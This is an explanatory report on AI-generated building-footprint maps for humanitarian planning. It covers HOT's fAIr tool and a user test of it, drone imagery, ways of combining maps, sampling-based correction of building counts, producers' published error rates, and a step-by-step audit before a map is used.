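Ramp (Replicable AI for Microplanning) was an attempt to let people in poorer countries retrain a model themselves. DevGlobal's *Ramp Baseline Model for Building Footprint Segmentation* (2022) describes the starting model, which was trained on images of eight countries, including Ghana, Malawi and South Sudan. The model has a separate category for the narrow gaps between buildings, to keep neighbouring buildings from being merged. DevGlobal's Ramp dataset series, made with the World Health Organization, contains 22 sets of labelled images, and a second person reviewed every label.

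HOT built its free tool fAIr on this model. A mapper outlines some local buildings, fAIr retrains the model on them and suggests more outlines, and the mapper corrects these before adding them to OpenStreetMap (OSM). HOT released the first version without assessing how accurate the retrained models were. *Assessing the performance of AI-assisted mapping of building footprints for OSM* (Zanchetta, 2024) tested them on 16 urban areas. In the preliminary results, the models did best in refugee camps and worst on the edges of cities, and were also weaker in dense areas and on cement roofs. Locally drawn outlines may be useful in camps, because *Mapping Refugee Camps with AI* reports that existing datasets concentrate on towns and serve camps poorly.

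NetHope's *fAIr, Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT)* says the AI tool fAIr doubles mapping efficiency. *User testing of AI-assisted mapping tool fAIr* (2025) found the opposite in a test at Masaryk University in Czechia. In November 2024, 26 people there mapped buildings for 45 minutes with fAIr and 45 minutes by hand in JOSM, a popular OpenStreetMap editor.

| Mappers | Buildings per minute, fAIr | Correct, fAIr | Buildings per minute, by hand | Correct, by hand |
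|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 beginners | 2.08 | 80% | 2.89 | 79% |
| 12 experienced | 1.84 | 75% | 5.69 | 93% |
| All | 1.97 | 78% | 4.23 | 86% |

The group drew roughly 2.4 times as many correct buildings per minute by hand as with fAIr. Beginners were about equally accurate with either method, but experienced mappers were much less accurate with fAIr, which often joined separate buildings into one outline.

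The test covers only the first version, and JOSM has special tools for drawing buildings. HOT has since added newer models. Herfort (2025) announced an evaluation of the old and new models in *An academic insight on the functioning of fAIr*, and *dinov3s-buildings* (kshitijrajsharma) describes another model. Neither gives accuracy figures, so the claim of doubled efficiency still lacks a published test.

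### Sharper images from drones

In Freetown, Sierra Leone, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) and local groups trained city staff and residents to fly drones. HOT's *15 Years Mapping Our World Together* (2026) reports that the project ran from March to July 2025 and photographed 80 square kilometres at 5 centimetres per pixel. A roof fills 100 times as many pixels in these images as in a typical high-resolution satellite image. The city council kept the equipment and uses the images for taxation, flood protection and waste collection.

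Drones are limited mainly by the area they can cover. The 2020 satellite scene of Amman covered seven times as much ground as the Freetown drone project. Drones therefore suit cities and camps better than whole provinces.

Mapping from sharp images also requires good labels and a good model. In GFDRR's African drone-image contest, the winning model had pixel-level precision of 92% and recall of 93%, with an overlap score of 0.86. A simple model built for the same images scored 0.59. The organisers found carefully checked labels much more useful than labels of mixed quality. The prizes totalled $15,000, which was small compared with the work of photographing and labelling 421 square kilometres.

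PLACE surveys countries with their governments and shares the images through a trust so that developers can train models on them. According to PLACE, models trained largely on North American images have mistaken flat concrete roofs in the Caribbean for car parks. More varied images should prevent such errors, but PLACE hasn't published a comparison of the same model before and after training on its images.

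### Newer maps with less detail

Sharper images don't help if they are five years old. The WSF Tracker, which uses free satellite images, is less detailed than a footprint map but has a new edition every six months. When Balogun and colleagues compared its editions, later ones generally had higher recall but lower precision, partly because the test counted new settlements as errors.

An agency could lay such a grid over a footprint map and list every 100-metre cell that the grid shows as built-up and the footprint map shows as empty. Each cell is a possible new settlement, but many will be false alarms, because a grid's errors tend to be where another map disagrees with it. The download is free, and most of the work is checking the list against a high-resolution image or calling someone nearby.

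### Combining maps

Agencies with two footprint maps can keep every building that appears on either (the union) or only those on both (the intersection). Suppose a district has 1,000 homes, and each map shows 700 of them plus 100 false buildings. If the maps make their mistakes independently and share no false buildings, the results are:

| | Real homes shown | False buildings | Recall | Precision |
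|---|---|---|---|---|
| One map | 700 | 100 | 70% | 88% |
| Union | 910 | 200 | 91% | 82% |
| Intersection | 490 | 0 | 49% | 100% |

A vaccination team that must not miss anyone would want the union of two maps, meaning every building that appears on either one. A company choosing one village for an expensive pilot might prefer the intersection, meaning only the buildings that appear on both. Maps tend to miss the same hard-to-see roofs. If one map misses 300 of 1,000 homes and the other also misses 200 of those 300, the union shows only 800.

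Of the cells that at least one of three maps of Africa showed as settled, only 24% were shown as settled on all three. A planner who kept only those cells would drop the other 76%.

Fonte and colleagues tested a merged map of OSM and Microsoft building outlines in and around Coimbra, Portugal. They deleted every Microsoft outline that touched an OSM building and added the rest to OSM. The merged map covered 87% of the building area on the city's own map, compared with 81% for Microsoft alone and 70% for OSM alone. Its total building area was 7% higher than the city map's, compared with 2% higher for Microsoft, but the city's map dates from 2007, so some of the excess may be new construction. About 81% of the merged area matched the city's map, slightly more than Microsoft's 79%, because OSM's better outlines replaced some of Microsoft's.

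This rule is very easy to apply, but it can lose homes. If Microsoft drew three touching houses as one shape and a volunteer had mapped only one of them, the merged map would omit the other two. The benefit also depends on OSM having good data in the area. *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping* (2025) describes a project that used a similar rule, adding only high-confidence buildings from Microsoft and Google where OSM had none.

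Volunteers can add homes that every model missed. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, more than 3,300 volunteers mapped 1.7 million buildings in 29 townships. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) counts 57% more buildings in this data than in AI-derived maps. In key districts of southern Lebanon, the difference was 65%. If every building the volunteers outlined exists, the AI-derived maps had at most 64% as many buildings as stood in the Myanmar townships and 61% as many as stood in the Lebanese districts. HOT was evaluating its own work, and it doesn't say how much of the difference came from newer images.

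### Correcting a total by sampling

An agency that can't improve a map can still measure its errors. Software divides the district into square tiles and picks some at random. People outline every building in those tiles from a recent sharp image, without looking at the map. Comparing their outlines with the map gives an estimate of its precision and recall, and from these the agency can estimate the real number of buildings:

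real buildings ≈ mapped buildings × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a map of a district shows 10,000 buildings, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75. Then 9,000 of the mapped buildings are real. Those 9,000 are 75% of all the real buildings in the district, so it has about 12,000.

If the sampled tiles contain 400 real buildings, recall could easily be four percentage points higher or lower than estimated, which puts the total between about 11,400 and 12,700. The true range is wider because a model tends to find or miss the buildings in one tile together, so it is better to sample many small tiles than a few large ones.

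The agency also needs a separate sample for each type of settlement, as this version of the same district shows.

| | Towns | Countryside | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped buildings | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Real buildings | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Estimate with one correction (× 1.2) | 9,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Estimate with separate corrections | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |

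A single correction gets the district's total right but wrongly assigns 1,000 of the countryside's buildings to the towns. If people had checked only the towns, they would have estimated the district's total at about 10,700.

Tiles that look empty on the map need their own sample too, because multiplying a count of zero by a correction factor can't add missing homes. If 1,000 tiles look empty and people find six homes in a random 50 of them, the map is probably missing about 120 homes across the 1,000 tiles. The sample doesn't show where the other 114 or so are. People reading images also overlook roofs under trees, so field staff should visit some of the tiles.

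The method also works for grids. Balogun and colleagues found that at 100 metres, 83 to 99% of the grids' typical disagreement with the reference data came from showing too many or too few built-up cells. Correcting the total removes this kind of error. At 10 metres the share was about 70%, and the rest came from putting built-up cells in the wrong places.

### Error rates that producers publish

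The World Bank's *Microsoft Building Footprints (MBF)* reproduces the precision and recall figures that Microsoft publishes for seven regions. The last column below shows the results of applying the sampling formula to these figures.

| Region | Precision | Recall | Real buildings per 10,000 mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 94.4% | 70.9% | 13,300 |
| South Asia | 94.8% | 76.7% | 12,400 |
| Central Asia | 97.2% | 79.5% | 12,200 |
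| South America | 95.4% | 78.0% | 12,200 |
| Caribbean | 92.2% | 76.8% | 12,000 |
| Middle East | 95.7% | 85.4% | 11,200 |
| Europe | 94.3% | 85.9% | 11,000 |

By Microsoft's figures, its map misses 29% of buildings in Africa and 14% in Europe. An agency shouldn't use these averages to correct the count for one district, because they combine towns and villages, which differ, and probably don't reflect places that Microsoft left out altogether, as it once did with Kinshasa.

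Independent checks of the figures have produced different results. Heidelberg University's GIScience blog reports that the quality of AI-generated buildings in one part of OSM broadly matched the claims of producers such as Microsoft, although many buildings were missing. The ten-city benchmark found much lower values for Microsoft, though dense city blocks and different matching rules could explain part of the difference.

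Google's figures are more local but less complete. Google lists the number of samples behind each tile's confidence cut-offs, so users can be wary of cut-offs that rest on few samples, but it doesn't publish recall for each tile. Gonzales notes that Google and Microsoft both report a recall of roughly 70% for Africa as a whole.

Neither Microsoft nor Google makes image dates easy to use. Microsoft said in 2022 that its images came from 2012 to 2021, a range too wide to show whether the map of a particular village is up to date. Google refers users to the historical images in Google Earth Pro, where they have to look up one place at a time, which is practical only for a small number of villages.

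Zhu and colleagues in Munich are unusually direct in stating that they neither trained nor validated their building-height model with African data. Anyone who uses those heights to estimate how many people live in a block of flats in Africa should check them first.

### An audit before use

Balogun and colleagues recommend choosing a map for its intended use and, where necessary, validating it locally. For a relief agency or health ministry, a workable audit might go as follows:

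1. Write down the decision the map will inform and which error would do more harm, a missed home or a wasted trip.
2. Check whether the map covers the whole district and how old the images are.
3. Draw random tiles from towns, villages, informal settlements and land that looks empty, in both richer and poorer areas.
4. Have two people outline the buildings separately, settle their differences, and send someone to visit some of the tiles.
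5. Calculate precision and recall for each group, with margins of error.
6. Apply the planning rule to a second map and list the places where the result changes.

The fifth step is the comparison researchers made in Tanzania and the Philippines, and the sixth is what they did with spraying rules in Zambia. A sample of 100 real buildings per group is enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 85% and 60% recall. Measuring a difference to within five percentage points takes more than 500 buildings per group. At the labelling speed in Amman, one person could outline 1,000 buildings in about three hours, so field visits would probably cost more than the labelling.

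The agency should decide before the audit what result would rule the map out. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept the map whatever the audit finds, because the campaign is about to start.

### Safeguards in the decision

Planners can also change the rule they use to choose places from a map. Suppose a programme serves villages with at least 25 homes, and an audit estimates that the map includes 50 to 80% of homes in the countryside. A village with 20 mapped homes probably has at least 25, and one with 13 might. Planners could accept villages with 20 or more mapped homes and ask local health workers about those with 13 to 19, instead of rejecting every village with fewer than 25. False buildings on the map would shift these limits a little. The change would require some phone calls, plus supplies for the additional villages that qualify.

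A programme can also hold back some supplies for places that teams or residents report after it starts. Zambian spraying teams added missing homes to their maps, but only in places they visited. Residents can report homes elsewhere. After Hurricane Melissa, HOT invited Jamaicans to send photographs, videos and locations through ChatMap, a chat tool. More than 2,000 people joined, and the campaign collected 234 reports. A government ministry representative called the tool invaluable for monitoring building damage.

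People without a phone or a signal can't report anything, so planners shouldn't take silence from a village to mean it needs no help. Phone reports add to a random sample but can't replace it.

Volunteers now also check some of fAIr's predictions before responders receive them, according to ISCN's *Tectonic shift in urban disaster response* (2026). They use the phone app MapSwipe, swiping to confirm or reject what the model has found. As with the damage checks in Venezuela, volunteers can find what the model missed only if organisers also show them places where it found nothing.

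### Money for mapping

Most of these remedies need people, and funding has become less certain. HOT describes 2025 as a difficult year with "tightened funding" and shifting priorities across humanitarian and development work. Yet it spent $7.25 million that year and projected spending $9.5 million in 2026, a 31% increase that depends on receiving the funding. HOT also wants to draw income from more sources and help local mappers win paid contracts.

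Its volunteers mapped 11 million buildings in 2025, about the yearly average since 2010, so the funding squeeze had not yet stopped the mapping. One organisation's accounts are weak evidence of how aid cuts have affected the whole field. Other organisations run and pay for the household surveys that population models need for calibration, so these accounts do not show how the cuts have affected those surveys.
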